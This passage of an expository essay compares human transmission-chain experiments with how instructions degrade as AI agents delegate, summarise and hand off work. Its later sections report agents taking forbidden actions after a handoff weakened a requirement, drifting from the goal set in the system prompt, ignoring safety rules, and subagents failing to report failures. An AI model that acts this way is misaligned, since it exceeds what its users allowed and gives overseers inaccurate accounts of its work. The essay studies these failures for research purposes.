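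The length limit doesn't explain the missing rules, because Liu had written a note for every world that stated all its rules in 300 characters. According to Liu, some rules become clear only when an agent can compare several attempts. An agent that sees a lamp blink once may not know that the blink matters, so it leaves it out of its note, and the next agent can't compare the blink with what happens later. GPT-6.1 Sol's results support this explanation, since its chains lost almost nothing in worlds that it could solve within two attempts.

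An orchestrator that delegates halfway through an investigation may have the same problem. It can pass on its conclusions, but it may not know which of its other observations will matter.

### What developers report

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described what went wrong when an orchestrator gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

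The account also recommends that subagents save results such as code and reports to files and send the orchestrator only a reference to them, to minimize the "game of telephone". This protects the results that subagents return but not the user's request as the orchestrator passes it to them, though the orchestrator could in principle put that in a file too.

Delegation still helped in Anthropic's own research tests, where a system with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. The tests favored tasks with many separate searches, such as finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. Agents that would otherwise run out of time or context may gain more from dividing such a task than they lose in the handoffs. The models in *Lost in Delegation* had only a few facts to find, so they had less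 to gain. Anthropic didn't measure how much information the handoffs lost, and both Claude models are now old.

More recent guidance is similar. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* adds that a brief should tell the subagent when to stop and report uncertainty, and advises users never to delegate "fix everything". *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, prompts its orchestrator to write self-contained briefs that include the reasons for a task and its constraints, and to preserve facts from subagents "without silently reshaping them". In the proof-writing system, the orchestrator can attach background files, such as a list of statements already known to be false, instead of repeating their contents in every brief.

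Most of this advice is meant to prevent vague briefs, but GPT-5's query about the Lord Huron song had a clear objective, which the subagent carried out correctly. An orchestrator that has to supply more background also has more chances to supply something false. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another agent system, points out that the orchestrator and subagent communicate in ordinary language, so getting the task right depends on the orchestrator's wording. Software could check that a brief has an objective and a deadline, but it would need the user's request to check that they are the right ones.

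Claude Code can avoid restating the task by starting a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. A fork receives the user's own words, but also everything the first agent has assumed since. The handbook recommends an ordinary subagent with a fresh context when the user wants an independent judgment.

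## What keeps a chain from drifting

Most chains can't avoid restatement the way a fork does, but in experiments, some conditions have reduced how much they lose. One is asking for accuracy, although in the Vanishing Hitchhiker chains this no longer helped preserve details by the fourth reproduction. Other conditions change what passes between links or what each link can see.

### Questions from the listener

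Tan and Fay (2011), in *Cultural transmission in the laboratory*, passed a story along chains of four people. In some chains, each person told the story to the next in a free conversation. In the others, each person listened to a recording and recorded their own version. Both kinds of chain lost details, but the conversations preserved the story more accurately. Most listeners asked for clarification or made small responses such as "uh-huh", and narrators with more engaged listeners recalled the story better. That last result is a correlation, and a narrator who remembers the story well may be easier to engage with.

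Listeners can ask questions to draw out details the speaker remembers but hasn't mentioned, such as how reliable a forecast sounded in Graeber and colleagues' experiment. But listeners may not know what to ask, and speakers can't supply information they never received. People in the triclosan conversations could ask anything, but the chains still lost about a fifth of the remaining information at each hop.

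Conversation may help less with practical skills. In *The Interactive Shaping of Social Learning in Transmission Chains*, Bietti, Bangerter and Mayor (2017) had pairs of students make ravioli for ten minutes and then teach the next pair, either face to face or by video. Teachers used 60% to 92% more words in person. The third pair in a chain made an average of 14.8 good ravioli after face-to-face teaching and 12.6 after videos, but results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Bietti, Bangerter and colleagues ran 48 chains in *Cultural transmission in a food preparation task* and again found no clear benefit from conversation, though pairs did better when their teachers gave them more information. Learners may have been able to work out much of what to do from the pasta maker and ravioli mold, whereas someone hearing a story can learn it only from what they are told.

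### Two sources instead of one

*One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) argues for learning from several sources. To see why the number of sources matters, suppose a listener picks up a given detail 80% of the time when the speaker knows it. Someone who hears the story twice from the same person then picks it up 96% of the time. But a person who missed the detail can't pass it on, so only 44% of such chains still have it after 20 hops.

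Now suppose each link is a pair of people, and each person hears the story once from each member of the previous pair. Everyone still hears it twice, but if one member of a pair has missed the detail, the other can supply it. After 20 hops, about 85% of people know the detail.

Eriksson and Coultas tested this comparison in *The advantage of multiple cultural parents in the cultural transmission of stories*. Participants received either the same story twice from one person or two possibly different versions from two people. Chains with two sources retained more of the story, both in writing and in speech. The calculation above assumes that both tellings are equally good and that their errors are independent, but in the experiments the first telling tended to be more accurate than the second. The figures of 44% and 85% are therefore only illustrative.

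### More material at each hop

In the weighted-average formula, people who receive several examples instead of one can rely on the message more. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, worked out how much this slows the drift. With *k* examples at each hop, the weight on the message is

*w* = 1 / (1 + noise variance / (*k* × prior variance))

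In the journey example, people expect the trip to last 50 minutes, and the first message gives 60. The weight was 0.8 when each person received one figure. The table shows what happens if each person receives several separate figures and passes on the same number of figures.

| Figures received at each hop | Weight on the message | Extra minutes left after ten hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
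| 4 | 0.94 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 7.8 |

Ten times as much material makes the drift about nine times slower.

To test the prediction, the researchers used the bar-length task, in which chains usually end on a rising line. They started every chain on a falling line and ran each chain for up to 11 people. Participants saw four examples once each in the first condition, four examples ten times each in the second, and 40 different examples in the third. All five chains in the first condition switched to the rising line, one of them after the first person. Only two of the five chains switched in each of the other conditions.

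Fifteen chains is a small sample, and a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time even if the amount of material made no difference. The experiment is even weaker evidence on whether repetition works as well as variety, because it could easily have missed a moderate difference between those two conditions.

Griffiths and colleagues open with a probably invented story from the First World War, in which "Send reinforcements. We are going to advance" reaches a general as "Send three and sixpence. We are going to a dance." They advise the commander to have his troops repeat the message several times, which should help with mishearing. Repeating a message is different from lengthening it, because forty examples of one line are all evidence for the same thing, while each of twenty details in a rumor has to be remembered separately.

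### Sessions that keep getting longer

Giving each learner more examples slows the drift, but no fixed number prevents it forever. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, imagine a chain of English speakers, each of whom spends a year teaching the next Quenya, one of J.R.R. Tolkien's invented languages. A learner may get an unlucky set of examples and settle on something closer to English, and the next learner has no way to know. However small the chance of this at each step, it is nearly certain to happen at some point in an endless chain.

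Chazelle and Wang proved that the original can survive if the teaching sessions get slightly longer along the chain. When there is a limited set of possible languages, this many examples at hop *t* are enough:

(4 / *d*²) × ln(*n* × *t* / (*ε* × *p*))

Here *n* is the number of possible languages, *p* is the learners' prior probability for the original language, and *ε* is the risk of losing it that the teachers will accept. The distance *d* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily examples distinguish the original language from the closest alternative.

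The proof adds up the risk of a mistake at each hop. The chance that a learner picks the wrong language falls exponentially as the session gets longer. If sessions grow with the logarithm of *t*, the chance of a mistake at hop *t* shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total risk stays below a fixed limit however long the chain is. If sessions have constant length, each hop adds the same risk, and the total grows without limit.

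On the bad phone line that confuses "bear" and "pear" one time in five, *d* is 0.6 and the prior for "bear" is 0.1. Every later listener has at least a 95% chance of ending up with "bear" if the speaker says the word 67 times at the first hop, 93 times at the tenth, 118 at the hundredth and 144 at the thousandth. A constant 67 repetitions would do almost as well in practice, since the risk at each hop would be below one in 100,000, so the theorem matters most for a chain that has to last forever.

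Continuous quantities are harder to preserve because there is always a slightly different value nearby. Chazelle and Wang's sessions have to grow roughly in proportion to *t* to preserve them. Logarithmic growth is again nearly enough if learners choose their teachers at random, probably because this shortens the path back to the original speaker. If each learner picks at random from all earlier speakers, including the original, the thousandth learner is on average seven or eight steps from the original.

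### Rhyme and rhythm

Acerbi and Tennie (2016), in *The Role of Redundant Information in Cultural Transmission and Cultural Stabilization*, distinguish two kinds of redundancy: copying the same thing repeatedly, and using several kinds of information that point to it in a single copying event. Rhymes offer the second kind. *Oral Traditions as Collective Memories* (Rubin, 2009) asks readers to name a building material, then a word that rhymes with "eel", then a building material that rhymes with "eel". Few people think of "steel" for either of the first two, but it is the only common answer to the third.

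Rubin and a colleague tested whether such cues protect words in a ballad about a train crash, "The Wreck of the Old 97". Twenty-seven students heard it ten times and recalled it ten minutes later. Another 27 heard a version in which the researchers had replaced 24 words to break rhymes or alliteration. Students recalled 51% of the original words and 24% of the replacements. Nobody who heard "mighty tough road" remembered it correctly, and one student changed it to "mighty rough road", the original wording, which they had never heard. The sound pattern can therefore help people correct errors as well as avoid them. Zeng's fixed JSON headings may have helped a small model in a similar way.

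This experiment measured only one step of transmission, but the children's rhyme "Eenie, meenie, miney, mo" has stayed recognizable since at least the 1880s. Rubin contrasts this stability with the rapid change in rumor chains. The comparison somewhat overstates how stable rhymes are, because people can still collect only the ones that lasted.

A rhyme also keeps its form better than its facts. In the 82 versions that Rubin's team found, the creature caught by the toe was variously a baby, a beatnik, a lion, a robber and a rooster, mostly two-syllable words that fit the rhythm. In the ballad, lines that people rated as important to the meaning were no easier to remember than others. A form can preserve a crucial word only if few other words fit in its place.

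### Showing a model the original problem

A model can reread its whole input, so memory aids matter less to it than access to the source. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, isolated the effect of that access. They had 21 open-weight models solve math problems in stages, with a separate call for each stage. In one version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output, while in the other it also received the original problem. The stages and their instructions were the same in both versions.

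In a four-stage pipeline, Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of the problems in one test set when the later stages couldn't see the problem, and 55.5% when they could. That was the largest gap among the 20 models compared on this pipeline and test set, but 17 of them did clearly better when the later stages could see the problem. A single call to the same Gemma model solved 79.5%.

Longer prompts might help for reasons unrelated to their content, so the researchers also gave three models a copy of the problem with nearly every word blanked out. This copy added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem but recovered nothing. Restoring half the words recovered almost nothing, presumably because models can rarely solve a math problem from half its words.

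Much of the loss came from one instruction, which told a stage to list the numerical quantities and what the problem asked for. Suppose Ann has 12 apples and Bob has three fewer than twice as many. A list of 12, three and two contains every number but leaves out how they are related. Adding "every relationship stated between them" to the instruction in a three-stage version reduced Gemma's gap from 36.5 points to 7.0. The addition reduced the gap for all nine models tested on the same problems.

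The researchers then put the lossy step in the middle of a pipeline and showed the original problem to only one stage. For all seven models, showing it to the stage after the lossy step helped more than showing it to the stage before. With Gemma, showing the problem to the later stage recovered 23.5 of the 25 available points, while showing it to the earlier stage reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. The earlier stage still had most of what it needed, and anything it added had to pass through the lossy step.

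The models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and nearly all the evidence comes from math. The gaps were smaller on the one other task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly. Newer models of this size still have this weakness. Gemma 4 12B solved 86.5% of the problems in a single call but scored 37 points lower when its later stages weren't given the original problems.

### Correcting an earlier stage's mistake

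In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first stage of a four-stage pipeline. "Re-derivability" is their term for how much of the information it needs a stage can work out again from the original problem. The table shows the share of 120 math problems that each model solved.

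| Model | Planted mistake, problem hidden from later stages | Planted mistake, problem shown | No mistake, problem shown | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 21% | 60% | 87% | 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 58% | 81% | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 58% | 83% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 37% | 38% | 52% |

Showing each model the problem roughly tripled its accuracy, but the mistake still lowered accuracy by 23 to 27 points for the first three. Llama's accuracy with stages was so low that the mistake made no detectable difference. Nearly all of the improvement came from showing the problem to the first stage after the mistake.

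Adding an agent to inspect the work helped only if the agent was shown the problem. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with an inspector that was shown the problem than with one that wasn't. An inspector that wasn't shown the problem changed no results for the two Qwen models, and when there was no mistake to find, it lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 19 points and Llama's by 13. Giving later stages the output of every earlier stage didn't improve accuracy either, because those outputs contained the mistake.

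Re-grounding may work partly by bypassing the chain, because a stage that sees the original problem can ignore the previous message and solve the problem itself. For problems this small, a single call avoided any loss between stages, and none of the staged versions reliably beat it.

### Agents with their own evidence

Even when a question has no answer that a later agent can work out, the agent may have its own evidence. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) ran chains of three agents that judged whether voters should remove particular Taiwanese officials in the 2025 recall campaigns. Every agent read the same background articles and official posts. The first agent also read ten social media comments, most of which favored removal. Each agent then passed its opinion and reasons to the next.

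The comments moved the first agent's opinion toward removal by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to 1. The shift was 0.105 for the second agent and 0.078 for the third, less than half the original. When an agent received an opinion that differed from the one it would have formed from the evidence alone, it moved an average of 24% of the way back toward its own. Hsu and colleagues call this re-anchoring. It resembles the journey example in which each person adds their own impression. A chain of three is too short to show whether the shift would eventually disappear. Jagiello and Hills found that people can also keep a slant when they have the evidence.

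Most of the influence came through the agents' explanations. When agents passed on only their opinion and confidence as numbers, the later agents' average drift from their own evidence-based opinions fell from 0.097 to 0.021. Only about 5% of the first agents' explanations repeated a claim from the comments, but the other agents in that group had still shifted their opinions, and the explanations had become more negative in tone. Checking the messages for false claims would have missed most of these changes.

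### When copies share an error

Several copies of a message help only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose a yes-or-no detail is wrong in 10% of copies. If three copies go wrong independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three inherit their errors from the same earlier version, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding copies doesn't help. If half of each copy's errors come from a shared source, the majority of three is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding copies can't bring this below 5%.

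Copies of one language model are unlikely to be fully independent. In Hsu and colleagues' chains, an agent repeated the opinion it received 76% of the time when the sender was the same model and 53% when it was a different one. Two copies of a model may agree because one defers to the other or because both interpret the evidence the same way. Either way, the second copy's agreement is weaker evidence than a different model's would be. Different models can also share errors, for example if they learned from the same false web page.

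A chain that copies faithfully also preserves whatever was wrong at the start. Suppose the journey takes 50 minutes but the first message said 60 because of a typing error. With one figure per hop, people's expectations would remove nearly nine of the ten false minutes within ten hops, but with ten figures per hop, almost eight would remain. Pinning an AI agent's rules has the same drawback, because a rule with a mistake in it returns unchanged after every summary. A form that repairs errors can also undo deliberate changes, as happened when the student who restored "mighty rough road" reversed the researchers' edit.

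## What the experiments predict for instructions restated by AI agents

None of these experiments tracked a user's instruction through several levels of agents doing real work. How well they predict what would happen to such an instruction depends on how closely a delegation chain resembles Bartlett's chains, and the two differ in several conditions that affect how accurately a message is passed on.

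| Condition | Serial reproduction | AI delegation chain | Effect of the difference on fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | Only the first person sees it | Varies with the software, but often only the first agent sees it | Raises it if later agents get the original, otherwise none |
| Cost of exact copying | High, because people have to memorize the wording | Almost zero | Raises it if agents do copy |
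| Reliance on memory | Heavy | None until compaction | Raises it |
| Same task at every hop | Yes, everyone reproduces everything | No, agents select and divide | Lowers it |
| Shared priors | Partly shared | Nearly identical if one model fills every link | Lowers it for unusual instructions, may raise it for ordinary ones |
| Feedback from the world | None | Often some, from files and tools | Raises it for facts, but not for the user's wishes |

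### Why the comparison may hold

Many subagents see only a rewritten brief. In Anthropic's software, a parent agent passes only the text of a prompt to its subagent, unless the subagent is a fork. If the parent leaves a decision out of the prompt, it won't reach the subagent, just as a detail that Bartlett's third participant left out couldn't reach the fourth.

A handoff that passes on most of a conversation can still remove an important instruction. *Multi Agent*, the documentation for a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a handoff that gives the next agent all the earlier messages except system messages, which are left out because they can confuse other agents. In Chen's experiments, a rule in the system prompt was safe during compaction, but this kind of handoff would remove it.

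Information can also get lost on the way back to the orchestrator, because subagents don't always report failures. Stojanovska and colleagues found that when a web page refused access, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% when an orchestrator had to delegate. An orchestrator's prior can also override an accurate report. In one case, a subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator's prior was 2022, and it concluded, "Subagent is wrong." However, orchestrators challenged fewer than 1% of correct answers.

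A chain made of one model also comes closer than any group of people to Griffiths and Kalish's assumption that all learners have the same prior. An error that seemed plausible to one copy of the model will probably seem plausible to the next. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add that agents carry out a wide range of instructions without questioning them, and expect small misunderstandings to spread down long chains in which each agent acts as "an unthinking router". They base this expectation on research about human organizations and did not measure the effect in agents.

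### Why it may fail

Software can easily forward an instruction unchanged, which Bartlett's participants couldn't do with the original story. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes agents that forward a task as they received it from those that split, trim or rephrase it, and only the second kind create a chain of restatements. In OpenAI's software for building agents, a handoff gives the new agent the whole previous conversation unless the developer filters it. Zeng found that even when a strong model does restate a brief, it loses very little if that is its only task.

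Developers also want a subtask to be narrower than the whole task. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises them to give each specialist "a narrow job". If a user wants a vacation planned, the brief for a subagent that only has to find flights can leave out the hotel without harm.

This objection applies to the work itself, but much less to the limits on it. Leaving out the hotel gives the subagent less to do, while leaving out "spend no more than $500" allows it to do more. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, say that in a well-formed system, authority shrinks as it passes down the chain. Software can enforce some of this. For example, a subagent without access to a payment card can't overspend, whatever is in its brief. But software can't easily enforce rules like "don't promise the customer a refund", so they have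 to stay in the brief.

The laboratory results better predict what happens to limits and doubts that agents restate in their own words than what happens to text that software copies.

### One instruction over four hops

Suppose the user with the slow web page writes: "Make the page load faster. Get it under two seconds. The database is probably to blame. Don't delete anything, except in the test copy." With three layers of subagents and one compaction, this message would go through four hops.

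The survival rates in the second column below are made up. Their order loosely follows the experiments, but they are not estimates for any model.

| Element | Survives one hop (assumed) | Survives four hops | Available to the last agent with the original attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: make the page faster | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Number: under two seconds | 97% | 89% | 97% |
| Hedge: "probably" | 60% | 13% | 72% |
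| Prohibition: delete nothing | 85% | 52% | 87% |
| Exception: the test copy | 80% | 41% | 84% |
| All five | 39% | 2% | 51% |

The third column is the one-hop rate raised to the fourth power, so the hedge survives in 0.6⁴, or 13%, of chains. If the losses are independent, all five elements survive in 2% of chains, which is the product of the five results. On average, 2.9 of the five elements arrive, but a fidelity score of 58% would not show how rarely all five arrive together.

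The parts of an instruction probably aren't lost independently, because an agent that shortens a brief may drop several at once. That would raise the estimated chance that the whole instruction survives above 2%, but not above 13%, the chance that its hedge survives, because the instruction can't survive whole without its hedge.

If the prohibition and its exception are lost independently, the prohibition reaches the last agent without the exception in 31% of chains, and the agent is merely too cautious about the test copy. In another 20%, only the exception reaches the last agent, and an agent that reads "deleting in the test copy is fine" has no reason to think that deleting elsewhere is forbidden. In practice, the exception would probably disappear along with the prohibition, because the user put both in one sentence.

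The weakest assumption is that each element is equally likely to be lost at every hop. Rumor chains and compacted summaries lost the most content at the start. If every element that survived the first hop also survived the later ones, the whole instruction would still be intact after four hops in 39% of chains.

If the user's message is attached at every hop, the last agent in every chain has all five elements in its context, and the instruction can fail only if that agent follows the brief instead. Jagiello and Hills' participants kept a slant from the previous message even with the source documents in front of them, so agents may not always follow the original.

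The last column assumes that each agent notices and restores half of what its brief is missing. If a share *s* of briefs contain an element that survives a hop with probability *p*, the share at the next hop is

*p* × (*s* + 0.5 × (1 − *s*))

The hedge then appears in 60% of briefs after one hop, 48% after two, 44% after three and 43% after four. The last agent restores it in half of the briefs that lack it, which raises the share to 72%. That agent has access to all five elements of the instruction in 51% of chains after four hops and in 50% after twenty. Without the original, almost no chain would deliver the whole instruction after twenty hops.

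Sun and colleagues tested how well restoring a requirement works by replaying 64 handoffs, most of which had weakened a requirement. Agents recognized the requirement as binding 6% of the time and chose a forbidden action 85% of the time. When the researchers added a full description of the requirement, recognition rose to 99% and forbidden actions fell to zero. The added description was short and explicit, though, and an agent might overlook the same rule in a long original conversation.

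Wording also made a large difference in a related test. Adding only a label that the action must stop reduced forbidden actions from 81% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73%. In a brief, "security approval is missing" is evidently much less effective than "do not send this without security approval".

Sun and colleagues also reduced forbidden actions to 1.6% by telling the last agent to check for authorization, although 95% of the handoffs were still damaged. The problem could return if that agent passed the same handoff to another agent that hadn't been told to check.

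### Predictions that an experiment could test

Predictions like these can easily be wrong. Bu and colleagues wrote down a rule in advance for which stages of a pipeline would lose accuracy, then tested it on new pipelines. Its predictions differed from those of a simpler rule in four cases. The simpler rule did better in three, and the fourth test was void.

If the earlier results carry over, agents should drop hedges first, then exceptions and prohibitions, then numbers, and finally the objective. Researchers could test this by sending many instructions with all five parts through chains of agents that divide up real work, and checking each part after every handoff. They would have to vary the order and wording, because a strict prohibition in the last sentence could well outlast a number in the middle. Wang and colleagues found that constraints survive compaction more often when users repeat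 them, put them near the end, or phrase them directly and strictly.

The differences between the elements should be largest when agents condense the brief. In Bu and colleagues' main tests, hiding the original problem lowered scores by an average of 15 percentage points when a stage had condensed it, and by 4 points when the stage had also kept the relationships between the quantities. If an orchestrator only has to reissue the whole brief, all five elements should survive about equally well.

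Agents will probably invent details mainly where an instruction is vague and the model knows something that seems to fit, as when GPT-5 mistook an unfamiliar novel for a song. If a user asks an agent to "fix the slow page from last week", a later brief may name a page and a cause that the user never mentioned. If twenty chains of the same model add a detail, many will probably add the same one, and researchers could try to predict it by first measuring the model's expectations.

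Chains made of one model should tend to go wrong in the same places. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested three copies of a model that had to judge a teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Some teammates were harder to judge than others, and this alone would make all three copies fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as independent errors would. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as this difference in difficulty would predict. Mixing models removes the extra errors specific to one model, but all the models will still have trouble with the hard cases.

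Other studies also found that different models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

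A chain that mixes models should therefore lose the habits peculiar to one model but still drop whatever all the models tend to drop, probably including hedges. Where the models differ, the result should be closer to the model that is least influenced by its input, as in Navarro and colleagues' simulations. Comparing chains of model A, chains of model B and alternating chains would test this. The evidence so far is indirect. Two models can make the same bad forecast because they lack the same news, which tells us little about whether they would both leave out "probably".

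Finally, a chain's length should stop mattering once the fragile elements have gone. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) found that when a language model learned from earlier output over ten generations, the changes shrank in the later generations and the difference between parallel runs more than halved. Length should also matter little if every agent has the original and uses it. Researchers could compare the fourth hop with the eighth in chains with and without the original. Both kinds of chain might look stable by then, but only the chains with the original should still have their hedges and exceptions.

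Most delegation chains probably end well before the eighth handoff. The wording of the first brief therefore probably matters more to a user than whether the brief passes through two agents or three.

### When the instruction survives but the goal drifts

An agent can gradually stop pursuing a goal even when the user's exact words are still in its context. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agents to maximize profit, but over 30 steps they received messages urging them to care about the environment instead. The researchers measured drift roughly as the share of the budget in stocks that went against the stated goal.

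GPT-4o mini drifted from the goal, but newer models kept to it with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave the newer models GPT-4o mini's history and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, even though they had resisted the pressure without that history. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal. The system prompt was intact throughout, so checking it would not have revealed the drift.

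The reverse can happen in a delegation chain. The subagent that looked up the Lord Huron song followed its brief exactly, but the brief contained an altered version of the user's question. Giving the current instruction to a fresh agent can distinguish the two problems. If the fresh agent does what the user wanted, the instruction is probably fine and the problem is in the old agent's history.

The distinction isn't always clear. In a harder version of the fund experiment, GPT-4o mini first had a temporary goal of reducing emissions and kept buying low-emission stocks after it should have switched to profit. Most of the models that took over identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the prompt required agents to use the whole budget, but some of it may have been confusion about what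 the budget included. In the earlier takeover test, GPT-5 mini did much better when the prompt explicitly counted the stocks it already held as part of the budget.

The effect also depends on the task. When agents had to order patients in a simulated emergency room, most recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The results show that inherited drift is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is in current agents, because these were all 2025 models and the fund experiments used only ten runs per condition.

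*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term constraint drift for cases where a safety rule stops governing what agents do, even if it still appears in the prompt or a summary. The term covers both a handoff that turns a requirement into a formality and an agent that ignores a clear requirement. Attaching the original instruction should help with the weakened handoff, while an agent that ignores a clear rule may need someone to monitor or restrict its actions. Monitoring isn't easy, because goal drift "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions" (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). For example, each purchase of a low-emission stock might look reasonable by itself.

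Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it in a summary. The omission would then be a result of the misbehavior, though a later reader might mistake it for the cause.

In a handoff, passing on the whole conversation may pull the next agent off course, while passing on only a brief makes it depend on someone else's wording. Sending the brief with the user's original message, but without the rest of the history, might avoid most of both problems. Menon and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, and it would not undo what earlier agents had already done, such as filling the fund with the wrong stocks.
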